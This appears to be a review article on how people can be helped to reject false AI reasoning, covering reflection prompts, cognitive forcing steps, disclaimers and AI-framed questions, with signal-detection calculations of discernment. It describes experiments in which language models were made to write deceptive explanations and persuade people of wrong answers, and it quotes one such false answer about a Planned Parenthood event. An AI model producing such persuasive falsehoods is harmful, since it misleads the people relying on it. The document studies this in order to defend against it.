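# Helping people reject false AI reasoning: reflection prompts, questions, warnings, flags and inoculation

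## False AI reasoning, the people who judge it, and how a defence is scored

Hundreds of millions of people now ask AI systems for information and advice. These systems can argue for their conclusions, some of which are false. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction have begun to test defences, meaning anything that helps the person reading an argument reject it when it is wrong. Studies of advice call that person the judge. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) give a reason to study these defences: many of the risks from an unreliable or misaligned system depend on human judgment, because the system does harm by persuading someone to adopt a conclusion or act on it.

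A reader might see the false headline "Planned Parenthood announced 'Abort-a-Palooza' on April 2", about the American reproductive health care provider, and ask an AI system whether it is true. The system answers that it is, because the organisation is launching a nationwide bus tour for a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology", with stops in several cities, including Raleigh. The answer is specific, calm and on topic. The reader doesn't know whether the tour exists, and a search may not settle it, since an event that never happened seldom has a page that denies it. But even if the tour were real, it would not show that anybody had announced an Abort-a-Palooza.

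GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, wrote that answer for an experiment. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) print it beside an honest answer from the same model, which stated that Planned Parenthood had said nothing about such an event. The bus-tour answer is a deceptive explanation, meaning AI-written reasoning that someone produced to support a false conclusion or attack a true one.

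### What deceptive explanations did to belief in headlines

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the experiment, reports on 589 Americans who gave 11,780 ratings of news headlines. Each person saw 20 headlines in random order and rated each on a slider from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their rating. Some participants got only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", while others got the label with a reason. Both groups received honest feedback on some headlines and deceptive feedback on others, so the design separates the effect of a false label alone from the effect of a false label with a reason.

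The researchers had GPT-3 complete the sentences "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" several times for each of 40 headlines. They ranked the explanations by how closely they matched the headline and how little they repeated themselves, then checked facts and logic by hand. This left 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. The honest and deceptive sets did not differ measurably in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so participants could not have used these features to spot the deception.

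Adding up the coefficients in the paper's main regression gives the average rating under each kind of feedback:

| Feedback from the AI system | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Honest label with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Deceptive label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Deceptive label with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

With honest feedback, people rated true headlines about two points more believable than false ones. A deceptive label nearly eliminated that gap, and adding a deceptive explanation led people to rate the false headlines as slightly more believable than the true ones. The label caused most of the change. The explanation lowered ratings of true headlines and raised ratings of false ones by about a quarter of a point each, a smaller effect than the paper's title might suggest.

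Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations moved headline ratings by about 0.7 of a point, compared with 0.4 for honest ones. They had not preregistered that comparison, and part of the difference may arise because people who already lean towards the truth have less room on the scale to move towards it than away from it.

The researchers sorted explanations into valid ones, which would guarantee the conclusion if they were true, and invalid ones, which only appear to support it. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less after an invalid deceptive explanation than after a valid one. For true headlines, the difference was not significant. These findings have drawn the most hope because, if people already discount invalid arguments, teaching them to look for the flaws might protect them. Many researchers, including Danry and colleagues, reason this way when they suggest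 critical thinking as a defence.

In the same data, an invalid explanation still raised belief in a false headline by a little under 0.6 of a point relative to an honest one, roughly as much as a deceptive label with no explanation (0.7). Most likely, bad logic removes the extra persuasion that an explanation adds, but the verdict itself still sways people. The people one would expect to be good at spotting bad logic did no better. Scores on the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, made no significant difference to how much deceptive feedback changed people's beliefs. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines *more* after a deceptive explanation. These analyses were exploratory, and a three-item test is a coarse measure. Jones and colleagues did find that people with a higher need for cognition,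 a taste for effortful thinking, were more resistant.

GPT-3 is several generations old, and one paragraph about a headline is weak persuasion compared with what current systems do. In a study by Jones and colleagues, participants answered questions in physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each. When nobody told participants which answers were right, an adviser that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that always argued for the right answer. In one transcript, an adviser that had been right four times in a row talked a participant out of a correct answer on the fifth question. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) extends the concern to beliefs that people hold outside a quiz.

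Expertise reduces the harm from wrong AI suggestions but doesn't eliminate it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. It suggested a category for each image without giving any argument. The suggestions were all right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was right to 19.8% when it was wrong, while very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

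Researchers have tried six broad kinds of defence against false AI reasoning. A reflection prompt is a request to stop and consider whether a claim or argument is sound. Cognitive forcing is a stricter version that makes the judge think or answer before the AI's conclusion appears or takes effect. An AI-framed question replaces the AI's conclusion with a question built from its analysis. Warnings and short lessons tell people in advance that AI output may mislead them, and sometimes how. A flag is a machine-made mark on a passage that contains an error, a fallacy or a manipulative tactic. Live monitors follow a conversation and alert the user while it is happening. Inoculation, or prebunking, has people practise on weakened and refuted examples of misleading arguments so that they resist later ones.

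### Four outcomes, and why two of them are errors

An AI conclusion is either false or correct, and the judge either accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI conclusion is false | Overreliance | Right to reject (share H) |
| AI conclusion is correct | Right to accept | Underreliance (share F) |

Overreliance is accepting an AI conclusion that is false. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. Underreliance is rejecting an AI conclusion that is correct. It is harder to notice, because a doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis may never learn that it was correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of good reliance that covers both errors, in which the judge can tell correct advice from incorrect advice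 and acts accordingly.

Two numbers summarise the table. H is the share of false conclusions that the judge rejects, and F is the share of correct conclusions that the judge rejects. A perfect judge has an H of 100% and an F of 0%.

Studies differ in which cases they count, which affects how comparable their results are. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a judge has decided a headline is true before the AI system agrees, the case gives no evidence about reliance, because nobody can tell whether the judge followed the advice or merely held the same view. Some researchers therefore compute H and F only over disagreements. H is then the share of cases in which judges who started out right kept their answer against bad advice, and F is the share in which judges who started out wrong refused good advice. These rates usually look worse than rates over all items because they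 leave out the easy agreements.

### Discernment and suspicion

Any defence that works will raise H. It can do this by helping the judge see which arguments are bad, or by making the judge distrust arguments in general. The first improves what psychologists call discernment, which is how well a judge separates true conclusions from false ones. The second changes what they call the response criterion, which is how readily a judge rejects conclusions, whether true or false.

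Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, explain the distinction with an example from Higham's own marking. He had marked student essays in Canada, where the average was about 70%, and used the same standard when he moved to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark. He then re-marked the essays, bringing the average down towards 62%. His opinion of the essays had not changed, only how he converted it into marks. A defence can likewise lead a judge to rate every argument lower without changing the judge's opinion of any of them.

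Signal detection theory, which psychologists use widely in memory research, separates discernment from the criterion. It treats each AI conclusion as giving the judge some feeling of wrongness. False conclusions give a stronger feeling on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, like two bell curves partly covering each other. Discernment is the distance between the curves. The judge rejects any conclusion that feels more wrong than a certain threshold, and that threshold is the criterion.

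H and F are enough to calculate both, with the help of a function called z that converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. z(p) is the number of standard deviations from the middle of the curve to the point that has a share p of the curve below it. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(20%) is about −0.84. The calculation uses z instead of subtracting percentages because a change of one percentage point is a larger move along the curve near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Going from 95% to 99% is about seven times as far along the curve as going from 50% to 54%.

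The two measures, for bell curves of equal width, are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The first measure, d′ ("d prime"), is sensitivity, the standard measure of discernment. At zero, the judge rejects true and false conclusions equally often, as if guessing. The second, c, is the criterion, which is high when the judge accepts most conclusions and falls as the judge rejects more. Its sign depends on what counts as a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit, so a positive c there means a sceptical judge, while here it means a trusting one.

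Many experiments collect ratings on a slider instead of a yes or no. The matching measure of discernment is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of true items accepted against the share of false items accepted at every possible cutoff. AUC is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect judge scores 1.

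A simpler method is to subtract the average rating of false items from the average rating of true items and call the difference discernment. Higham and colleagues show why this misleads. They held discernment fixed, using two bell curves one standard deviation apart, and varied only how people used a seven-point scale. The difference was about 1.0 when people spread their answers over the whole scale, and 2.2 when they mostly answered 1 or 7. AUC moved by less than 0.02 across the configurations they tried. Something similar seems to have happened with *Bad News*, a game that teaches players the tricks of fake news. The original study reported improved discernment because ratings of fake posts had fallen further than ratings of true ones. When Higham and colleagues reanalysed the data, AUC was 0.82 before the game and 0.83 after, which is well within chance, while the criterion had clearly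 shifted towards distrust. Altay and Pfänder have set out to reanalyse the wider literature on such training for the same reason. It is therefore worth checking how researchers computed discernment in older papers that report an improvement.

Belief shift, the other common outcome, is the change in a person's stated belief from before to after an AI argument, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. It captures changes that a yes-or-no answer would miss, such as when a reader's belief in a headline rises from 20 to 45 but they still call it false. It has the same weakness as H. A smaller shift towards false conclusions could mean that judges recognise the conclusions as false or that they have stopped changing their beliefs in response to any argument. Only the shift towards correct conclusions can distinguish these explanations.

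### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a judge rejects 50% of false conclusions and 20% of correct ones. Two defences each raise the rejection rate for false conclusions to 65%.

| | H | F | d′ | c | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Defence A | 65% | 32% | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| Defence B | 65% | 20% | 1.23 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

For the starting point, z(50%) is 0 and z(20%) is −0.84, so d′ is 0.84. Under defence A, z(65%) is 0.39 and z(32%) is −0.47, so d′ is 0.85. Sensitivity barely changes, and nearly all of the change is in the criterion, c. Defence A makes the judge more suspicious but hardly any better at telling falsehoods from correct conclusions. Defence B catches just as many falsehoods as A without making the judge reject more correct conclusions than at the start, and d′ rises to 1.23. The criterion also falls a little under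 B because the judge rejects more overall, but this is harmless when all the extra rejections are deserved. The AUC column assumes the same bell curves.

Real defences can closely resemble A. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment from the 2025 CHI conference on human-computer interaction that tested three interventions against overreliance on language models. All three reduced overreliance in at least some configurations, but they generally did not make reliance more appropriate. In some conditions, participants grew more confident after making bad decisions.

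The same arithmetic also applies to things that make people trust AI, such as citations. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians dermatology questions, first unaided and then with an AI answer and its cited sources. The physicians also judged whether each source supported the answer. When they saw no support, they kept their own correct answer in 92% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and refused good advice in 66% of the cases where they themselves were wrong. When they saw support, the figures were 35% and 23%. Between the two conditions, d′ goes from about 0.99 to 0.34 and c from −0.91 to 0.56. Physicians accepted much more advice, both good and bad, when the citation looked right, and if anything they were worse at telling the two apart. These numbers are rough. The 35% is 8 cases out of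 23, and in the other 15 physicians gave up a correct answer for a wrong one with a plausible source. Chanda and colleagues also observed which citations the physicians found convincing rather than assigning them at random.

### When a defence pays

Defence A is not worthless. Whether it helps depends on how often the AI system is wrong. Let q be the share of AI conclusions that are false. Let r be the gain in rejecting false conclusions, and l the loss in accepting correct ones. For every hundred conclusions the judge meets, the defence turns 100 × q × r overreliance errors into right answers and creates 100 × (1 − q) × l new underreliance errors. Overall accuracy rises when the first number is larger than the second, that is, when q·r > (1 − q)·l, and this rearranges to

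q > l / (r + l)

For defence A, r is 15 points and l is 12, so the break-even point is 12/27, or about 44%. If a smaller share of the AI system's conclusions is false, the judge does better without the defence. For defence B, l is zero, so the defence helps if any of the system's conclusions are false.

How often AI systems are wrong varies a great deal, but several measured settings lie well below 44%. The model behind the physicians' assistant in the study by Chanda and colleagues was right on about 86% of the questions eligible for it. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets of people taking AI advice, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos, and the AI was right 77% of the time. With those two error rates, and with an artificial mix of half true and half false, the invented judge's accuracy comes out as follows:

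| Share of AI conclusions that are false | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 75.8% | 67.6% | 77.9% |
| 23% | 73.1% | 67.3% | 76.6% |
| 50% | 65.0% | 66.5% | 72.5% |

At the physicians' error rate, defence A lowers accuracy by eight points. More scepticism towards AI would also have lowered accuracy in the ten datasets, because the judges were already too sceptical. When the AI disagreed with them, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. That gives an H of 80%, an F of 66% and a d′ of about 0.43, which means they were suspicious of the AI's advice but not good at telling when it was wrong. Most of that advice was a bare prediction or probability with no argument behind it, so people who face a well-argued falsehood may start with a different level of scepticism. The physicians, who saw an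 answer with sources, were close to neutral overall.

A fair objection is that the two errors seldom do equal harm. Accepting a false all-clear on a tumour is much worse than asking for a second opinion on a correct one. If one overreliance error does as much harm as k underreliance errors, the condition becomes q > l / (k·r + l). When k is 5, defence A breaks even at an error rate of about 14%, which is low enough to justify it for some uses. Underreliance can also be the more harmful error, for example when a patient turns down correct treatment. In practice, rejecting an answer often means checking it, which takes time. A defence that makes people check everything may be tolerable for a dozen decisions a day but unworkable for a thousand.

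The formula also treats r and l as fixed when q changes, which may not be true. People are likely to behave differently when half the answers contain an error than when one in seven does.

### Why the test needs correct conclusions as well

A study that shows people only deceptive items can measure H but not F, so the researchers cannot calculate l, d′ or c. In such a study, defences A and B would both raise H from 50% to 65%, and the researchers could not tell which one they had.

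Experiments commonly test people only on statements that use a manipulative technique. Higham and colleagues describe one such experiment, on short YouTube videos that teach viewers to recognise techniques such as the false dichotomy. People who had watched a video were better at naming the technique in a statement. But because every statement used one, the experiment could not show whether the videos also led viewers to find false dichotomies in ordinary sentences.

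Adding only a few correct items does not fix the problem. The *Bad News* study that Higham and colleagues reanalysed had seven fake posts and two true ones, and with two true items a person's F at any yes-or-no cutoff can only be 0, 50 or 100%. The correct items should also come with arguments as fluent as the deceptive ones. Otherwise a judge could score well by distrusting every long explanation, and would then reject correct conclusions that need one.

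Realistic error rates cause the opposite problem, because a study collects very few false conclusions when the AI system is right six times out of seven. Chanda and colleagues logged 736 decisions, but their estimate of how well physicians resist bad advice comes from only 48 of them. Researchers who want more precision can raise the share of false items, often to half. That gives a decent estimate of both H and F, but it also sets q at 50%, above the break-even point of a defence like A, so overall accuracy will favour suspicion. The solution is to ignore overall accuracy, take r and l from the study separately, and combine them with the error rate of the setting of interest.

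## Prompts to reflect and steps that force a pause

Most attempts to make people check AI output start from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast and automatic and relies on rules of thumb. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and people use it sparingly because it takes effort. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the theory to AI advice. Designers who had AI systems explain their suggestions assumed that users would read each explanation and notice when the reasoning failed. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that users instead formed a general impression of the system's competence, partly from the mere presence of explanations, and decided from that whether to follow it. If so, interrupting this quick judgement should help by giving people a chance to deliberate.

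Interruptions come in three strengths. The weakest is a reflection prompt, which is a written request to think, verify, or consider whether a claim is accurate. The other two are forms of cognitive forcing. In the milder form, the interface delays the AI's answer or shows it only on request. In the stronger form, readers must commit to something before continuing, such as their own answer or a written reason.

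*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a rival account of why these prompts and steps should work. In this account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it, and forcing steps change that effort. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone.

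The two accounts lead to different expectations. If people simply fail to start thinking, any good interruption should help. If they are weighing the effort involved, the effect should depend on what the step makes harder or easier. Making advice harder to use should lead people to use less of both good and bad advice, while making it easier to check should help them tell good advice from bad. The experiments since 2021 fit the second account somewhat better, though most did not set out to compare the accounts.

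### The 2021 meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues showed photographs of meals to 199 adults in the United States and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each meal, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system suggested swaps and estimated the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. It was right on three-quarters of the questions. On the rest, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate in the photograph and suggested replacing something else. The researchers chose these errors, which imitated accidental mistakes in image recognition, and did not write the explanations to defend a falsehood.

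Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. Three others added a step that forced a pause. "On demand" hid the suggestion behind a button. "Wait" showed a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image. "Update" had participants answer first, then showed the suggestion and let them revise. Some participants worked without AI.

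| | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: picked the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| AI wrong: followed its suggestion | 64% | 48% | – |
| All questions: picked the right ingredient | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Steps that forced a pause cut overreliance by 16 points, and the three designs did not differ significantly from one another. On the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

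Accuracy over all questions hardly changed, so the gain on wrong suggestions must have come with a loss on right ones. The simulated AI was wrong 25% of the time. At that rate, the averages imply that when the AI was right, participants picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time under the ordinary designs and about 67% under forcing. That makes r about 19 points and l about 5, so the break-even error rate is about 21%, only just below the AI's 25%. These figures come from rounded averages, so the true break-even point could be some way from 21%, but the same steps might well have lowered accuracy with a noticeably better AI.

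The evidence that users disliked the forcing designs is a little weaker than later papers often imply. Participants rated them as more complex, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale, but the differences in trust and in wanting to use the system again were not significant. Buçinca and colleagues did find that the less people trusted and liked a design, the better they tended to do when its suggestion was wrong.

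Buçinca and colleagues also split participants at the median on need for cognition. Among high scorers, forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57%. Among low scorers, the drop from 50% to 37% was not significant, though they also picked the right ingredient more often. On the full task, only the high scorers improved. The researchers worried that such steps would widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking and people who don't.

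People who enjoy thinking followed wrong suggestions *more* often than people who enjoy it less, under both kinds of design. The comparison is rough, because the second group made many more mistakes of their own and so had fewer chances to adopt the AI's. Still, the result is awkward for the theory, since one wouldn't expect it if overreliance came mainly from a reluctance to think.

### Accuracy prompts and other lines of text

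The best-known reflection prompts are accuracy prompts, which psychologists developed for social media. A typical one asks a user to judge whether a single headline is accurate before scrolling on. The idea is that people often share a false story because it is funny or suits their side, and would have noticed it was false if they had stopped to consider its accuracy. On their own, such prompts have modestly improved the balance of true and false headlines that people say they would share.

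That result is about attention and comes from headlines without supporting AI arguments, so it may not carry over. Someone who asks an AI system whether a headline is true is already thinking about accuracy, so a reminder adds little. The reader usually lacks a way to find out. Accuracy prompts may do more in combination with other methods, since Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies in which inoculation against emotional manipulation improved discernment only when paired with an accuracy prompt.

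*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), the 2025 CHI experiment mentioned earlier, tested whether a line of text could help people reject false AI reasoning. The 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the contents of jars in two photographs. They answered alone first, then again after seeing advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half of the logic advice was deliberately wrong and included reasoning for the wrong option. These explanations were therefore deceptive, although nobody had tuned them to persuade.

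Bo and colleagues showed one group the plain advice. For a second group, they added a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". For a third, they coloured words the model had assigned a low probability, to signal uncertainty. A fourth group got an "implicit answer", reasoning that pointed to an option without naming it, so participants had to work out which one.

The paper reports how often people followed good advice and how often they refused bad advice, over cases where the advice differed from their first answer. Swapping one wrong option for another counts as overreliance. For the logic questions, these rates convert into H, F and d′ as follows:

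| | H (bad advice refused) | F (good advice refused) | d′ | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 44% | 34% | 0.26 | – |
| Disclaimer | 56% | 29% | 0.70 | none |
| Uncertainty colouring | 62% | 48% | 0.36 | 44% |
| Implicit answer | 63% | 42% | 0.53 | 30% |

The colouring worked much like the invented defence A, making people reject nearly as much good advice as bad. The implicit answer did somewhat better. The disclaimer, the easiest of the three to add, seemed to help people both accept good advice and reject bad advice, and Bo and colleagues call it the only intervention that improved appropriate reliance.

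The evidence that one sentence can do that is thin. The improvement has a p-value of .04 in a table with 36 comparisons, it rests on two questions, and it did not recur on the jars. Bo and colleagues expect users to learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer. They also asked participants not to consult outside sources, so participants could only "verify" an answer by thinking again. A user who looked something up might gain more.

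The jar experiment tested a step that made advice laborious to use. The implicit answer left out the last line of the calculation, so participants had to do the sum themselves. They spent nearly twice as much relative time on the advice as people who saw it plain. If any real movement towards the advice counts as reliance, they rejected 43% of bad advice instead of 15%, and 33% of good advice instead of 9%. They were more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad, with d′ staying near 0.3.

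All four groups had first answered alone, which is already a forcing step (Buçinca and colleagues called it "update"), so the comparison measures what each intervention adds to that step. Deciding first may also make people who chose a wrong answer more likely to reject the correction. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI system's triage recommendations more when these matched their own judgement. Such an effect would also fit the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, in which people who disagreed with correct advice mostly kept their own answer.

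### Settings in which forcing steps failed

Buçinca and colleagues took the idea of cognitive forcing from medicine, where it covers checklists, diagnostic time-outs and deliberately ruling out an alternative. They cited evidence that such steps improve diagnosis, but the medical evidence is mixed. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), on ophthalmologists working with AI, cites a 2014 controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues whose title reports the "ineffectiveness" of forcing strategies against diagnostic bias. The review *Who Does What?* mentions alert fatigue among physicians and work in which forcing steps made people defer to the machine more.

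In a psychiatry study with 373 participants, three different forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into decisions about violence risk. The failure was most pronounced among people low in need for cognition. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who cite the study, describe the AI as biased and give no separate figures for correct recommendations.

Pausing may be especially ineffective when the adviser is biased. *Just Following AI Orders* describes an experiment in which people responded to mental health crises by sending either medical help or the police. Without advice, their choices showed no bias. With recommendations from a biased algorithm, both clinicians and lay people sent the police more often when the emergency involved African-Americans. Each recommendation to call the police can look prudent by itself because the bias exists only in the pattern across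 cases, so someone who stops to think about a single case has no error to find. This is one plausible reason for the psychiatric result, but the experiment did not test it.

De Jong and colleagues (2025) tried a different kind of forcing step, withholding some of the AI's reasoning so that users would have to reconstruct the rest. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, these partial explanations reduced reliance on incorrect answers compared with no explanation, but complete explanations reduced it further. Their summary does not cover how the incorrect answers arose or whether reliance on correct ones changed. Dual-process theory would predict that partial explanations work better, since they demand more thought. The cost account correctly predicts the opposite, because a complete explanation is easier to check than a partial one.

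### Forcing steps for AI-written plans

Many AI systems now show a plan before they carry out a long task, and users can approve a faulty plan as easily as a faulty answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared forcing steps for such plans in an experiment with 214 people. For each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting, participants saw a plan and a draft by GPT-4o and rated how ready these were for use. They then completed a forcing step, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it.

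In the "assumptions" step, participants chose at least one line of the plan and said what the AI had assumed in writing it, either by picking from a list or in their own words. In the "what if" step, they named the most critical line and described what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both steps, and a fourth only clicked a button to proceed.

Three of the five plans contained a planted error: a missing step, a wrong step or some irrelevant steps. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to make these errors, and each draft followed its faulty plan. The errors were deliberate, then, but the model did not argue for them. To score the results, the researchers checked whether the written feedback identified the error, or correctly found none. The differences were small, and the order of the groups is more informative than their exact rates:

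| Step | Accuracy of feedback | Overreliance (3 faulty plans) | Underreliance (2 sound plans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Highest | Lowest | Lowest |
| Both | Second | In between | Second lowest |
| No step | Third | In between | Highest |
| What if | Lowest | Highest | Second highest |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions step reduced overreliance most effectively. That step had the lowest overreliance rate, but the only significant difference in overreliance was between it and the "what if" step. No forcing step differed significantly from having no step in overreliance, underreliance or accuracy. The paper's regression model adds to the uncertainty. In it, the assumptions group ranks last in accuracy, and people do better on the faulty plans than on the sound ones. Both findings reverse the main results, so the outcome was probably coded backwards. The underreliance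 figures come from only two sound plans, one of which was a warm-up task with a 45-word draft.

The interviews suggest how the assumptions step might help. One participant had skimmed a draft and was unsure where to begin. When asked to name an assumption, this person went back to a line of the plan and noticed that the AI had used information the task never supplied. The question made checking easier by narrowing the search to a single line. The "what if" question is harder, because people have to imagine a change and follow its effects through the rest of the plan. Several participants found it tiring, and some went over the plan's existing logic instead of imagining an alternative.

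The two steps also differed in how their questions were written. GPT-4o wrote the assumptions questions separately for each line of each plan, while the "what if" questions came from a template. The advantage may therefore come from tailoring questions to a particular argument, regardless of what they ask about.

Combining the two steps showed no measurable advantage over using either one alone, although people rated the combination as the most helpful. Poonsiriwong and colleagues likewise detected no added benefit from requiring people to reply in writing to a live warning.

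### What a judge can find by thinking

A pause can only help people use what they already know or can work out. The meal experiment gives a rough idea of that limit. On the questions that the AI got wrong, people without any AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time. Ordinary AI advice lowered this to 8%, and steps that forced a pause raised it to 27%, recovering a little under half of the loss. The main source of carbohydrate was visible in the photograph. On the logic questions in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, participants working alone got 36% right, where guessing would give 20%, so most of them had little knowledge or skill of their own to use.

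The false answer about Planned Parenthood has both kinds of flaw. A careful reader can notice the gap in its logic without special knowledge, but can't tell whether the bus tour exists just by thinking about it.

The harder problem is that reflection can make things worse. A little algebra shows when. Suppose that a judge who doesn't check an argument still rejects a share s of false conclusions out of general suspicion. A judge who does check finds the flaw with probability k. When the check turns up nothing, the judge rejects a share s′. Checking then changes the chance of rejecting a false conclusion from s to

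k + (1 − k)·s′

which is lower than s whenever

k < (s − s′) / (1 − s′)

If s′ equals s, checking never does harm. But someone who has worked through a fluent argument and found nothing wrong has a new reason to believe it, so s′ may well be smaller. If judges reject 30% of falsehoods on suspicion without checking, but only 10% of those they check without finding the flaw, reflection backfires for any judge whose chance of finding the flaw is below about 22%. A persuader can exploit this by hiding the flaw better, which lowers k, or by making the argument more satisfying to read closely, which lowers s′.

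Nobody has measured s′ directly in these experiments, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Bo and colleagues found that, on the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones. People who like effortful thinking showed more resistance in the quiz by Jones and colleagues, but reflective people had no such advantage in the headline experiment by Danry and colleagues. This may be because a person who thinks hard can sometimes work out the answer to a probability or physics question alone, but would find it much harder to work out whether an event in a headline happened.

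The usual designs also give judges one-sided material to reflect on. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticizes cognitive forcing for this. The interface delays the recommendation, but the explanation still concerns only the machine's own choice, so the judge thinks about the case for one answer without a comparable case for the others.

A person who starts to doubt may not turn to their own reasoning either. Shaw and Nave propose adding a "System 3" to dual-process theory, for thinking that happens outside the brain in an AI system. In Shimabukuro's (2026) summary of the proposal, System 3 can support a person's own deliberation but can also override or displace it. If that is right, an interruption may send the user back to the AI.

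In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 77 people ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot whose responses contained plausible misinformation planted by the researchers. A search engine was open beside the chat. The researchers logged clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting, and scored how much of the misinformation reached the final answers, which measures overreliance but not underreliance. People whose answers contained little misinformation tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they pasted. Among those whose answers contained a lot, one recurring pattern was to hesitate over a false response, ask the chatbot a follow-up question, and then accept what it had said. These are correlations, and the same hesitation may have helped other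 users avoid the misinformation. But the people who showed this pattern had already paused without a prompt, and they took their doubts to the same chatbot that had given them the false response.

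## AI that asks questions instead of stating conclusions

An AI-framed question gives a judge some help in finding a flaw, whereas a pause gives only time to look for one. The question points to one part of the argument and leaves the judge to decide whether that part is sound. This resembles the assumptions step that Ghosh and colleagues tested on AI-written plans, except that the question is based on the system's own verdict on the argument.

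### From verdict to question

The system first analyses the argument and reaches a verdict. It then turns the premise or inference on which the verdict depends into a question, without stating the verdict. The simplest version only rewords the statement as a question. In a medical example from *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025), the explanation that a patient has the flu because of a headache becomes the question of whether flu follows from a headache.

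Business Digest's *Don’t believe everything AI tells you!* describes an argument from the main experiment on this format. It held that violent video games cause aggression, because someone who lost at Counter-Strike stabbed another player. An AI system could respond in several ways:

| Format | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Verdict | This argument is invalid. |
| Explanation | This argument is invalid because one violent player does not show what such games do to players in general. |
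| AI-framed question | If one person who played a violent game was aggressive, does it follow that anyone who plays one will be? |

The question is a reworded version of the one in the experiment, and the other two are illustrations.

Both accounts from the previous section predict that the question should help. It interrupts quick acceptance, as a forcing step does, and it makes checking easier because the judge has only one inference to examine. People may also resist a correction less when they feel they reached it themselves, which would matter most on topics where they have already taken a side.

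The question's move from "one person" to "anyone" nearly gives the answer away, though, and a judge who has seen a few such questions could learn that "does it follow" usually means "it doesn't". Part of any benefit may therefore come from a clear hint about the flaw.

### The 2023 experiment on divisive statements

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, who later ran the headline experiment, tested this format in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023). They asked 204 participants to judge whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. One group saw AI-framed questions, another saw causal explanations of the AI's verdict ("this is so because"), and a third got no feedback. The group that saw questions recognised logically flawed statements significantly more accurately than either other group. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*,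 the questions also made people want to check more sources before making up their minds.

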